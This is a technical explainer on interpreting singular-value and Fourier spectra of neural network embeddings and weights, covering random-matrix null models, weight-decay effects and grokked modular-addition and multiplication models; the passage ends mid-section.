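Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the output of the softmax. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) therefore adjusts each language model's unembedding matrix before decomposing it, by multiplying in the learned weights of the last normalisation, centring the matrix over the vocabulary and, for models with LayerNorm, removing the direction that LayerNorm deletes. The remaining singular values describe differences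 between tokens that can affect the prediction, but they don't rank directions by importance. In ten models, changes along the smallest singular directions moved the logits less than random changes of the same length but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much, on average.

### Token frequency and the shared mean in text models

In models of natural text, the largest singular values often have little to do with what words mean. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) examined several published sets of word vectors, mostly with 300 dimensions, and found that the words in each set share a common vector, their mean, which is between one sixth and one half the average length of a word vector. If all the vectors have the same length, a mean half that long accounts for a quarter of their total squared length, in one direction out of 300. After centring, about ten directions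 still dominated, and the top two largely tracked word frequency. Subtracting the mean and the top two or three directions improved results on most word-similarity tests.

Researchers call this unevenness anisotropy. Most of it comes from a shift of the whole cloud of embeddings away from the origin, which centring removes. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, recount how later work found language models' embeddings spread almost evenly around their own centre, although researchers had first thought they filled a narrow cone.

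Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, attribute the shift to Adam, the usual training algorithm. Suppose the model gives token $i$ probability $p_i$ and the correct token is $t$. Training pulls the output vector of $t$ towards the final residual stream vector $h$ by an amount proportional to $1 - p_t$, and pushes every other token's vector away by an amount proportional to $p_i$. The probabilities sum to one, so these changes cancel and the mean output vector does not change. But Adam scales each token's step according to the size of its recent gradients, which gives rare tokens relatively large steps, so the changes no longer cancel and the mean drifts.

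Giving all tokens the same scaling greatly shortened the mean embedding vector in a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. The vector's length fell from 0.82 to 0.03 times the average embedding length. At 0.82, it would account for about two thirds of the total squared length if all the embeddings were equally long. The test loss also fell slightly, from 3.03 to 2.97, so this model didn't need the large shared direction to predict well.

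That explanation applies to output embeddings, and to input embeddings only when a model uses one table for both. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares separate and shared tables early in the training of a billion-parameter model. The separate input table had hardly changed from its random starting values, with vector lengths between about 0.8 and 1.0. In the output table and the shared table, vector lengths rose with token frequency, then fell for the most common tokens. The spectrum of a separate input table is therefore a poor guide to that of an output or shared table, and vice versa.

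*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between pairs of input embeddings is between 0.01 and 0.13 in five recent models and 0.45 in the smallest, SmolLM2-135M. If all the vectors are scaled to length one, this average is roughly the mean direction's share of the sum of squared singular values. Even 0.01 is far more than an average direction's share in a space with thousands of dimensions. GPT-OSS-120B probably just has very long embeddings, since its mean vector has length 22 but its average cosine is only 0.05. The paper instead calls the model exceptionally anisotropic because of the length of its mean vector.

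Researchers still disagree about what else causes anisotropy and whether it does harm. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, cite evidence that some earlier conclusions came from unreliable measures, that attention itself may produce anisotropy, and that concentrating vectors along a few directions may help models generalise. Some of this evidence concerns vectors inside the network, not the embedding table, so it doesn't carry over directly to the table's singular values.

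Centring doesn't remove every effect of frequency. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, found that in three families of language models, the directions at both ends of the unembedding's spectrum have the strongest effect on the logits of the 100 most common tokens. Frequency also affects the singular values if the matrix stacks the embeddings of all the tokens in a text, instead of using each row of the table once. For example, if two tokens have perpendicular vectors of length one, and one token occurs 100 times and the other once, the stacked matrix has singular values of 10 and 1. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) uses the same reasoning to derive long-tailed spectra from word frequencies alone.

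In the addition model, every number occurs about equally often, so frequency can't explain the embedding matrix's large singular values. A mean shared by the embedding vectors still could, which is a good reason to subtract it before counting the large singular values.

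## Comparing a spectrum with that of a random matrix

To count the large singular values of an embedding, a researcher has to know how large a singular value can get by chance. This requires a null model, which is a matrix or network without the structure in question. A singular value larger than the null model allows is called a spectral outlier. The spectrum of a pure noise matrix falls steeply even though noise favours no direction, because the decomposition orders directions from the one along which the random points happen to spread the most to the one along which they spread the least. A researcher can easily mistake this spectrum for a few strong directions followed by a tail of weak ones.

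### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Fill a table of $n$ rows and $d$ columns, with $n$ no larger than $d$, with independent random numbers of mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which dates from 1967, describes the singular values of such a table when it is large. They lie between two edges,

$$\sigma_- = s(\sqrt d - \sqrt n), \qquad \sigma_+ = s(\sqrt d + \sqrt n)$$

and their density at a value $\sigma$ between the edges is

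$$P(\sigma) = \frac{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 - \sigma^2)(\sigma^2 - \sigma_-^2)}}{\pi\, n\, s^2\, \sigma}$$

The random numbers don't have to be Gaussian, as long as their variance is finite. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) notes that uniform and Gaussian starting weights give the same distribution of singular values.

The addition model's embedding has 113 rows and 128 columns. The singular values of a noise matrix of this shape lie approximately between $0.68s$ and $21.9s$, so the largest is about 32 times the smallest. The tenth largest is about $18s$ and the median is about $9.4s$. The top ten directions of the noise matrix are 9% of all its directions but hold 27% of the total squared length.

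The participation ratio of pure noise follows from two averages. The squares of the singular values add up to $nd\,s^2$ on average, and for Gaussian entries their fourth powers add up to $nd(n+d+1)\,s^4$. The ratio is therefore close to

$$\frac{(nd)^2}{nd(n+d+1)} = \frac{nd}{n+d+1} = \frac{14{,}464}{242} \approx 60$$

A random matrix of the same shape as the embedding has a participation ratio of 60 and a stable rank of only about 30. A participation ratio of 60 in a trained embedding is therefore not evidence that the model uses about half of the 113 available directions.

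How far a noise spectrum falls depends on the shape of the matrix. The addition model's neuron-to-logit matrix is 113 by 512, and for noise of that shape the edges are $12.0s$ and $33.3s$, which differ by a factor of only 2.8. A spectrum that falls by a factor of ten would therefore be clear evidence of structure in this matrix, although it is unremarkable in the embedding.

### How strong a pattern has to be

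The spiked model adds a single pattern to the noise:

$$E = \theta\, u v^T + \text{noise}$$

Here $u$ is a list of length one with an entry for each token, $v$ is a direction in the embedding space, and $\theta$ is the strength of the pattern. The top singular value doesn't rise smoothly with $\theta$. In a large matrix, it stays at the edge until the strength reaches

$$\theta_c = s\,(nd)^{1/4}$$

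and the top singular vector has nothing to do with the pattern until then. Above the threshold, an outlier appears at

$$\sigma_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sqrt{(\theta^2 + n s^2)(\theta^2 + d s^2)}}{\theta}$$

For a 113 by 128 matrix, the threshold is about $10.97s$, half the upper edge. The last column of the table below gives the squared cosine between $u$ and the outlier's singular vector, where 1 means perfect recovery.

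| Strength of the pattern | Largest singular value | Squared cosine with $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| $5s$ | $21.9s$ | 0 |
| $10.97s$ | $21.9s$ | 0 |
| $15s$ | $23.0s$ | 0.48 |
| $20s$ | $26.0s$ | 0.71 |
| $30s$ | $34.0s$ | 0.87 |

These formulas are exact only for infinitely large matrices, but they work well at this size. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) simulated 100 noise matrices, each 100 by 200, with two planted patterns, and the average squared cosines differed from the formula by only 0.001. At $\theta = 15s$, more than half of the squared length of the singular vector is noise, so the singular vector of an outlier just above the edge is a poor estimate of the pattern behind it.

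In the addition model, a pattern is a wave. A wave with a direction of length $A$ has a singular value of about $7.5A$, so it reaches the threshold when $A$ is about $1.46s$. If the wave is spread evenly over 128 columns, its amplitude in each column is $1.46s/\sqrt{128}$, or about $0.13s$, and it accounts for less than 1% of the variance of each entry. Nobody would notice a wave this weak in a plot of a single column, but any stronger wave produces an outlying singular value.

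A weaker wave produces no outlier, but a researcher who knows which wave to look for can still detect it. The researcher multiplies the embedding by that wave, scaled to length one, and measures the length of the resulting vector. Pure noise gives a length of about $11.3s$, which varies by about $0.7s$ from one noise matrix to the next. A wave of strength $10s$, below the threshold, raises the length to about $15.1s$, an increase of more than five times that variation. The Fourier spectrum of an embedding uses this kind of test, so it can reveal structure that doesn't show up in the singular values.

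Thamm and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a network is trained to imitate another network of the same design whose weights are random. A perfect imitation could have exactly those random weights, in which case its spectra would follow the Marchenko–Pastur law even though training had determined every weight.

### Estimating the noise level

In a finite matrix, the largest singular value fluctuates around the edge. For 113 by 128 Gaussian noise, it averages about $21.6s$ and varies by about $0.4s$, so it sometimes exceeds the edge of $21.9s$ by chance. Nishikawa and colleagues raise the cutoff using the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes these fluctuations. Their setting allows one noise matrix in ten to exceed the cutoff, which raises it to about $22.1s$. For a matrix this small, generating a thousand random matrices and computing their largest singular values is just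 as easy.

Choosing $s$ is harder. The obvious choice is the standard deviation of all the entries in the trained matrix, but the patterns themselves contribute to it. *Grokking on modular addition*, a collection of training runs on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a model for addition modulo 113 whose embedding has four frequencies that together account for 92% of its total squared length. Suppose that embedding is also 113 by 128, and scale it so that its total squared length is 100. The four frequencies then have eight singular values of about 3.4. The table shows how the cutoff depends on the method of estimating $s$.

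| Source of $s$ | Estimate of $s$ | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 0.083 | 1.8 |
| Only the remaining 8% | 0.024 | 0.5 |

All eight singular values pass both cutoffs. But if a fifth frequency accounted for 6% of the total, most of the remaining 8%, its two singular values would be about 1.7 and would fall below the higher cutoff.

Researchers therefore try to estimate $s$ from the bulk, the part of the spectrum below the outliers. A simple method is to divide the median singular value by 9.4, since a few large patterns barely change the median. Thamm and colleagues fit a modified Marchenko–Pastur curve with an adjustable upper edge. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two other methods, one that matches the middle of the spectrum to the Marchenko–Pastur law and one that smooths the spectrum before fitting it. In the first layer of a network trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset,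 these two methods found 226 and 260 outliers among 1,024 singular values. The choice made little difference to their goal of compressing networks without losing accuracy, but it matters much more for counting features.

Any such estimate assumes that the bulk is noise, which is doubtful for the addition model. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so every training step multiplies each weight by 0.999 before adding the update from the data. After 40,000 steps, the contribution of the starting value has shrunk to about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ of its original size. The bulk therefore comes from training, and there is no particular reason to expect it to look like independent random numbers.

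### Choosing a null model

In 1965 the psychologist John Horn proposed parallel analysis to decide how many factors underlie a set of test scores. The method generates random data with the same number of people and tests, computes the strengths of its factors, and keeps only the factors of the real data that are stronger than the random factors of the same rank. Plotting an embedding's singular values against those of a random matrix applies the same idea.

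Researchers usually scale the random matrix so that its squared singular values have the same sum as those of the trained matrix. Two different spectra with the same sum of squares must cross, because the one that is higher at some ranks must be lower at others. The rank at which the trained curve falls below the random one is therefore not a count of features.

The random matrix is also only one of several possible null models, and they test different things.

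| Null model | What it preserves | What a departure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh Gaussian matrix | Shape and overall variance | The entries are not independent numbers with equal variance |
| Random rows with matched norms | The length of every row | The directions of the rows are not random |
| Shuffled entries | Every value, but not its place | The arrangement of the values has structure |
| The model's own initialisation | The exact starting weights | Training changed the spectrum |
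| Model trained on shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs and training method | The rule behind the data changed the spectrum |

Row lengths alone can produce an outlier. A row of 128 independent random entries has a length of about $11.3s$. If one row is four times as long, the matrix has a singular value of at least $45s$, even if that row points in a random direction. This singular value would stand out against those of a Gaussian matrix, but not against those of a matrix whose random rows have the same lengths as the original's. This matters mostly for models of text, where the length of a token's vector often depends on how common the token is.

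Shuffling the entries removes any pattern across rows and columns but keeps the mean. If the entries of a 113 by 128 matrix have a mean of $m$, the mean contributes a pattern of strength $120m$, which passes the threshold once $m$ exceeds about $0.09s$. Shuffling doesn't remove the resulting outlier, or one caused by a single entry with a value well above $11s$.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, use outliers that survive shuffling as a warning sign. They trained a modular-addition transformer for much longer than usual. After it had learned to add, its accuracy on unseen pairs collapsed while its accuracy on the training pairs stayed perfect. During the collapse, large outliers appeared in the shuffled versions of its weight matrices. Prakash and Martin attribute them to a large shift in the mean of the weights. A researcher who compared the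 unshuffled matrices only with the Marchenko–Pastur law could have mistaken the same outliers for newly learned structure.

The model's own initialisation is the natural comparison for seeing what training changed, but it can miss what was learned when the weights hardly move. Thamm and colleagues trained one image classifier in this regime, called lazy learning. The Marchenko–Pastur spectrum of its second hidden layer stayed almost unchanged, although the network classified 50.4% of unseen images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Restoring that layer's starting weights reduced the accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something. This became visible when they subtracted the starting weights from the final ones and analysed the difference. In the addition model, almost nothing of the starting weights survives, so subtracting them would add a full matrix of noise to the embedding.

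Only the last null model in the table includes the effects of training. The researcher gives every training pair a random answer and trains a new model with the same settings. This model can only memorise, so any outliers it develops are unrelated to addition. It requires a full training run, which takes little compute for a one-layer transformer but a lot for a language model. An untrained network with random weights takes less compute, but like a fresh random matrix it leaves out the effects of training.

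### Why an outlier is not yet a feature

The step from "this matrix has outliers" to "this matrix has learned features" is longer than it looks:

1. The Marchenko–Pastur law assumes that the entries are independent, have mean zero and have the same finite variance.
2. An outlier is evidence that at least one of these assumptions fails, but not which one.
3. Training breaks independence whatever the model learns. In an ordinary layer, the update from one vector passing through it is the product of a column and a row. It therefore changes many entries in a coordinated way, even if the label is wrong.
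4. To attribute an outlier to the task, one therefore has to rule out the other things that training does, such as weight decay and memorisation.
5. Even an outlier that comes from the task may belong to a direction that the rest of the model ignores. Deleting the direction and measuring the loss is one way to find out.

Weight decay is the most important rival explanation for small models. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, show that it affects a product of two matrices differently from a single matrix. (This is a different team from the one that measured vector lengths in BERT.) Take one direction in which the data call for a strength of $t$, and let the model supply it as a product $ab$. The quantity to minimise is

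$$\tfrac12 (t - ab)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2 + b^2)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. For a given product, the penalty is smallest when $a = b$, and it then equals $\lambda ab$. The best product is therefore $t - \lambda$, or zero if $t$ is smaller than $\lambda$. A single weight $w$ with the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ ends up at $t/(1+\lambda)$ instead, which is never zero. With $\lambda = 0.4$, five directions of different strengths come out as follows:

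| Strength in the data | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two matrices | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Single matrix | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The data contain five directions, but the product keeps only three and enlarges the differences between them. For whole matrices, the penalty on the two factors becomes a penalty on the sum of the product's singular values, known as the nuclear norm. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the two penalties are equal at every local minimum of the loss, and that under idealised training the gap between them shrinks exponentially fast, long before training converges.

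An attention head contains two such products, the QK and OV circuits. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs to read 20 pairs of tokens, followed by the first token of one pair, and produce its partner. Stronger weight decay on the attention layers gave QK and OV products of lower rank. They saw the same effect in language models with 125 million parameters. With the decay on the MLPs fixed at 0.1, raising the decay on attention from 0 to 0.1 to 0.25 gave perplexities of 11.72, 11.67 and 11.70 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text). Large differences between these models' spectra therefore correspond to almost no difference in performance.

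The effect may be weaker in modern language models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on models with a billion parameters. The usual weight decay of 0.1 left both the QK and OV products with nearly full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the QK product but hardly affected the OV product.

The addition model's weight decay of 1.0 is high enough to be a concern here, although the effect also depends on the learning rate and the length of training. The theorem doesn't exactly cover this model, because its embedding is a single matrix that the heads multiply by further matrices, which also decay. Still, weight decay probably helps explain why so few directions remain, though not which ones. In the example above, the surviving directions are the strongest in the data, so weight decay and learned features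 can both help explain the same outliers. The number of outliers is less reliable as evidence, because it would have been different with a different $\lambda$.

Memorisation can also produce structured directions. Prakash and Martin trained a handwritten-digit classifier on only 1,000 images without weight decay. When its accuracy on unseen digits was highest, the top singular vector of the first layer, drawn as an image, was a smooth ring. Later, as that accuracy fell to about half, the vector came to resemble a particular figure 8. Over the same period, the average number of outliers that survived shuffling in this layer rose from 0 to 7.5. They conclude that the network had stored individual training examples. These directions were learned from the data, but they made the model less accurate on new images.

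### Evidence that outliers mark learned features

Despite these rival explanations, several groups treat outliers as a sign of learning, with some justification. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, found that smaller and older networks have a size scale that separates signal from noise in their singular values. Thamm and colleagues support this with evidence that doesn't depend on the size of the singular values. In a noise matrix, the entries of each singular vector follow a bell curve. In a trained image classifier, most singular vectors still passed this test, and the spacing between neighbouring singular values also matched the prediction for random matrices. The vectors that failed were concentrated among the largest singular values, so the sizes of the singular values and the entries of their vectors both indicate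 structure in the same few directions.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, extended the argument to three language models, BERT, Pythia and Llama. They computed the directions along which each layer's inputs vary most and compared them with the singular vectors of the layer's weights. In one BERT layer with 768-dimensional inputs, the outliers' singular vectors had cosines above 0.5 with one of these directions. A random vector's largest cosine with any of the 768 directions would be about 0.12. Pythia's attention output matrix, which had no outliers, showed no such overlap. Some layers also had outliers below the lower edge, and their vectors also overlapped with the input directions, so examining only the largest singular values can miss structure among the smallest.

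This is good evidence that the outliers come from the data rather than chance, but weaker evidence that they are features of the task. Each update to a layer is built from that layer's inputs, so gradient descent tends to align the weights with common inputs whatever the labels are. A model trained on shuffled labels would probably show some of the same overlap. Staats and colleagues also found matrices whose spectra had changed mainly through regularisation, which includes weight decay.

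### Spectra without a clear edge

Counting outliers makes sense only if the spectrum has a gap or at least an edge. In large modern networks, Martin and Mahoney instead found heavy-tailed spectra, in which the values thin out gradually and no scale separates signal from noise. Their theory describes the density in the tail by a power law, $x^{-\alpha}$, where $x = \sigma^2$ is a squared singular value and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) argues that $\alpha = 2$ marks ideal learning and the boundary with overfitting. On this view, the shape of the whole tail shows how well a layer has learned, and looking for individual features above a cutoff is a mistake.

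Thamm and colleagues dispute the power law itself. They tested it on eight spectra and rejected it in six. They regard the exponent as a rough way to describe spectra rather than a real property of them. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, add that the shape of a matrix changes the exponent, for the same reason that it changes the Marchenko–Pastur edges. A well-trained 512 by 100 layer can look badly trained because it is far from square. To correct for this, they cut every matrix into blocks of the same proportions and combine their spectra. This improved the pruning of language models, so the exponents evidently carry some useful information about layers.

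Power-law exponents are less informative for a model that does addition. Prakash and Martin measured an exponent near 2 in their addition model's embedding when the model generalised best, as the theory predicts. But they also describe nearly all the model's layers as strongly overfit at every stage, including when it answered unseen pairs correctly. An embedding made of a few circles has too few large singular values to establish a power law, and there is no reason to expect one.

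Heavy tails may also come from the training method. Hu and colleagues cite theory that connects heavy tails with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. If random batches produce occasional very large weights, these can create outliers of their own. This can't have happened in the addition model, because Nanda and colleagues computed every update from all the training pairs at once.

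GPT-2's embedding table is an intermediate case. Seddik subtracted the mean from its 50,257 rows of 768 entries and found that the spectrum has roughly 10 to 30 outliers above a smooth bulk, and that the bulk's shape closely matches a theoretical curve. Seddik presents this as support for treating an embedding as a few signal directions plus noise that is equally strong in all directions.

Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the singular values of a noise matrix of this shape would lie between $196s$ and $252s$, so the largest would exceed the smallest by only 28%. For the curve, Seddik instead used a generalisation by Jack Silverstein and Zhidong Bai that allows the noise to be stronger in some directions than in others, and estimated those strengths from the same table. The close match is therefore less surprising than it looks, because the null model already includes much of the structure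 in the data. The result supports the claim that a few outliers lie above a broad bulk, but not that the bulk is equally strong in every direction.

The size of the table also affects what the outliers mean. A planted pattern produces an outlier when the typical size of its entries exceeds $s/(nd)^{1/4}$, which is about $0.09s$ in the addition model's embedding and $0.013s$ in a table as large as GPT-2's. With a large vocabulary, even a faint regularity, such as a slight effect of word frequency, can therefore produce a clear outlier.

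## Reading singular vectors: why the choice of basis matters

Singular values can suggest how many strong directions an embedding has, but finding out what those directions encode requires looking at the singular vectors. In the addition model, a singular vector may mix several waves, so a plot of its 113 entries can look like noise. Researchers therefore often compare the embedding with a set of waves chosen in advance.

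### The Fourier transform of an embedding

Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant, 56 cosine waves and 56 sine waves. The discrete Fourier transform finds the amount of each. Applied to every column of the embedding, it gives two vectors for each frequency $k$:

$$c_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{113}} \sum_a \cos(w_k a)\, e_a, \qquad s_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{113}} \sum_a \sin(w_k a)\, e_a$$

The strength of frequency $k$ is $\sqrt{\|c_k\|^2 + \|s_k\|^2}$, and a plot of the 56 strengths is the embedding's Fourier spectrum. The transform loses no information, because the waves are perpendicular and the squared strengths, including the constant's, add up to the total squared length of the rows. Unlike the singular value decomposition, the transform uses directions that don't depend on the data, so a noise matrix whose entries have standard deviation $s$ has a nearly flat Fourier spectrum, with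 every strength close to $16s$. The singular values of the same matrix fall steeply.

Nanda and colleagues found six frequencies with significant strength in the addition model's embedding, but only five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) in the neuron-to-logit matrix. Counting the frequencies in the embedding alone would therefore overestimate how many the circuit uses.

It is unclear why the sixth frequency is there. Training must keep renewing it, since weight decay would otherwise have erased it long before step 40,000. It may still matter little, because Adam can turn a tiny gradient into a full-sized step.

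Embeddings can also contain a wave well before the model generalises. *Grokking on modular addition* includes 400 training snapshots of its model for addition modulo 113. Frequency 34 formed a clean circle after 4,100 passes through the data, but accuracy on unseen pairs exceeded 90% only after about 10,000. Frequency 25 grew to 7% of the embedding's squared length by pass 12,000 and then faded. A second run with the same settings, random seed and data ended with five frequencies instead of four, according to the model card because of rounding differences on the GPU.

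### When singular values are nearly equal

A model made of circles has groups of nearly equal singular values, and within such a group the individual singular vectors mean very little. Suppose that two singular values both equal $\sigma$. Their part of the matrix is $\sigma(u_1 v_1^T + u_2 v_2^T)$, and it stays the same under the replacement

$$u_1 \to \cos\varphi\, u_1 + \sin\varphi\, u_2, \qquad u_2 \to -\sin\varphi\, u_1 + \cos\varphi\, u_2$$

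as long as $v_1$ and $v_2$ change in the same way. Every angle $\varphi$ gives an equally valid decomposition. For a single circle this is harmless, because it only turns the plot. With two equal circles, the group has four singular values, and the vectors can mix waves of different frequencies.

Take the numbers 0 to 4 and an embedding with two equal circles, of frequencies 1 and 2. The software may return the cosine and sine of frequency 1 as the top two components, or it may return the two cosines:

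| Number | Cosine and sine of frequency 1 | Cosines of frequencies 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (0.31, 0.95) | (0.31, −0.81) |
| 2 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, 0.31) |
| 3 | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−0.81, 0.31) |
| 4 | (0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.81) |

The points in the middle column lie on a circle. In the last column, the five numbers land on only three points, so a reader of that plot would wrongly conclude that the embedding doesn't distinguish 1 from 4.

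Something similar happens in *Grokking on modular addition*, where a plot of the top two principal components looks the same for the untrained model and the finished one, which adds perfectly. The finished embedding has four frequencies, and its eight largest singular values are 6.19, 6.00, 5.63, 5.43, 5.18, 4.85, 4.73 and 4.63. The squares of these eight values add up to about 230, or 92% of the total of 250 for all the squared singular values, and the top two components account for 30% of that total. The eight values agree with the other figures on the model card.

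The plot probably went wrong because it mixes mainly two circles, those of frequencies 21 and 44. The strongest frequency, 21, holds only 27.2% of the total, so the top two components can't be its cosine and sine. The top four components hold 54%, almost exactly the combined share of frequencies 21 and 44. If both circles were perfect and perpendicular, all four singular values would be about 5.8. Small imperfections make these values differ and determine which mixture comes first.

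The remedy is to project the embedding onto the plane that contains $c_k$ and $s_k$, one frequency $k$ at a time, which reveals all four circles. Between 97.6% and 99.6% of the variation in each plane has the right frequency. The baseline for comparison is about 50%, because even in pure noise this method picks the plane that contains the most of the chosen wave.

### A dense spectrum for multiplication

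The Fourier transform also has a weakness, because it assumes the tokens are in a meaningful order. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. Addition and subtraction gave embeddings with a few strong frequencies. For multiplication, the embedding used all the frequencies about equally, with stronger cosines than sines, and the researchers concluded that multiplication needs all the frequencies.

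There is another way to order the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. Every number except zero appears once, so 3 is what mathematicians call a primitive root. The discrete logarithm of a number is the power of 3 that produces it:

| Number $a$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Wave $\cos(2\pi \log a / 6)$ | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

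Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms. For $4 \times 5$, the logarithms are 4 and 5, which add up to 9, or 3 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 3 is 6, which is the remainder when $4 \times 5 = 20$ is divided by 7. A model that can add angles can therefore multiply if its embedding puts each number at the angle of its logarithm. The wave in the bottom row jumps up and down from left to right, but it is a smooth cosine when the numbers are ordered by logarithm (1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5).

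The ordinary Fourier transform doesn't isolate this wave. Suppose an embedding places the numbers on a perfect circle in the order of their logarithms, with zero at the centre. A classical theorem about Gauss sums, which combine the two kinds of wave, implies that this embedding has exactly the same strength at every ordinary frequency. Its ordinary Fourier spectrum is therefore as dense as possible, even though the embedding is as simple as possible in logarithmic order. The singular values can't show which order makes it simple, because they don't depend on the order of the rows.

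The logarithm may also explain the stronger cosines. Modulo 113, changing $a$ to $113 - a$ adds 56 to its logarithm, half the full cycle of 112. A wave with an even frequency in the logarithm therefore has the same value at both numbers, so the ordinary transform represents it with cosines alone, while odd frequencies give only sines. The same rule holds modulo 97, so a model that mostly used even frequencies would have the bias that Furuta and colleagues saw. They don't report frequencies in logarithmic order, so this is a guess.

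One of their experiments fits the logarithm account well. They froze everything in a trained addition model except its embedding and unembedding, trained those two tables on multiplication, and the model learned to multiply. When they instead froze an addition model's embedding and trained the rest, it learned less well, even with 90% of all pairs as training data. This is what one would expect if the two tasks differ mainly in how the model looks up numbers. The method isn't very reliable, though, because a subtraction model with everything but those two tables frozen had trouble relearning even subtraction.

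### Four frequencies in logarithmic order

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reported that small networks could learn multiplication but gave no formula for their weights. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gave one in which each neuron's weights are a wave in the discrete logarithm and a separate neuron handles zero. The formula uses many frequencies across the network but only one per neuron. The paper also found that the weights of trained networks without attention are periodic when reordered by discrete logarithm.

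*The Discrete-Log Clock*, by Huu Danh Nguyen, brings this analysis to a transformer with the same design and training settings as the addition model. The task is multiplication modulo 113 without zero, which leaves 12,544 pairs, and the primitive root is again 3. (The paper says that earlier work on multiplication used only the ordinary transform. This is true of Furuta and colleagues, but not of *Grokking Modular Polynomials*.) Nguyen computed the same measures in both orders:

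| Measure | Ordinary order | Logarithmic order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the frequency strengths | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Participation ratio over frequencies | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Frequencies above five times the median strength | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their variation at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's strongest frequency | 5% | 93% |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all the frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if one frequency has all the strength. Four equal frequencies out of 56, with nothing else, would give 0.93. A weak background can lower this to 0.58 because the coefficient uses strengths rather than their squares. This would happen if each of the other 52 frequencies had about 4% of the strength of a key frequency, and the background would then hold only about 2% of the total squared length.

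The 496 neurons that respond at these frequencies are better evidence than the embedding. An embedding could contain waves that the model doesn't use, such as the sixth frequency in the addition model.

### Seven directions and an effective rank of 10.3

The four key frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. The first three each supply a cosine and a sine. Frequency 56 is half of 112, so its wave is

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi \cdot 56 \log a}{112}\Big) = \cos(\pi \log a) = \pm 1$$

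and its sine is zero for every number. Together the four frequencies supply seven directions, not eight. The single direction of frequency 56 also has a simple meaning. It separates the numbers with even logarithms, which are the squares modulo 113, from the rest. In the example modulo 7, the squares are 1, 2 and 4.

Nguyen reports an effective rank of 10.3 for the embedding but doesn't give the formula. This is compatible with seven strong directions, though a reader who knew the addition model could easily take it for ten directions, or five circles. If seven directions are equally strong and the other 105 share the remaining squared length evenly, the entropy-based rank reaches 10.3 when that remainder is only 6% of the total. The participation ratio reaches 10.3 when the remainder is about 18%. We therefore can't tell from the effective rank alone whether there are three further features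 or just a weak background.

### What remains untested

Nguyen found sparse spectra for ten primes between 59 and 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. Modulo 113, about 80% of random seeds led to the same mechanism. Nguyen calls this universal, which is too strong for 80%, and doesn't describe what the other models learned.

The paper also reports no experiment that removes frequencies. It measures only the embedding and the neurons, and its account of the attention heads and the final scoring follows the addition model. So there is good evidence that the model represents logarithms as angles, but less evidence that it computes its answers from these four frequencies in the way described.

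The account makes an unusually precise, testable prediction. Of the four frequencies, only 47 is odd. The other three give the same value to $c$ and $113 - c$, so only frequency 47 distinguishes these two answers. For $5 \times 9$, for example, removing it should leave the model unable to choose between 45 and 68, though still able to rule out the other 110 answers. Accuracy should therefore fall to about one half rather than one in 112. If it fell much further or hardly at all, the account would be wrong or incomplete.

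### Searching for a basis

The wrong basis can hide a pattern, but trying bases until one looks sparse doesn't show that a pattern exists, because some basis always will. The embedding's own singular vectors are one example. Sorting the tokens can mislead in the same way. If the tokens in a plot of pure noise are numbered by their angle around the centre, they will go round it in perfect order.

A search through random orders of the 113 tokens will eventually find one in which even pure noise has a strong frequency. The table shows roughly what share of a noise vector's squared length the strongest of the 56 frequencies has after such a search. The average frequency has 1.8%.

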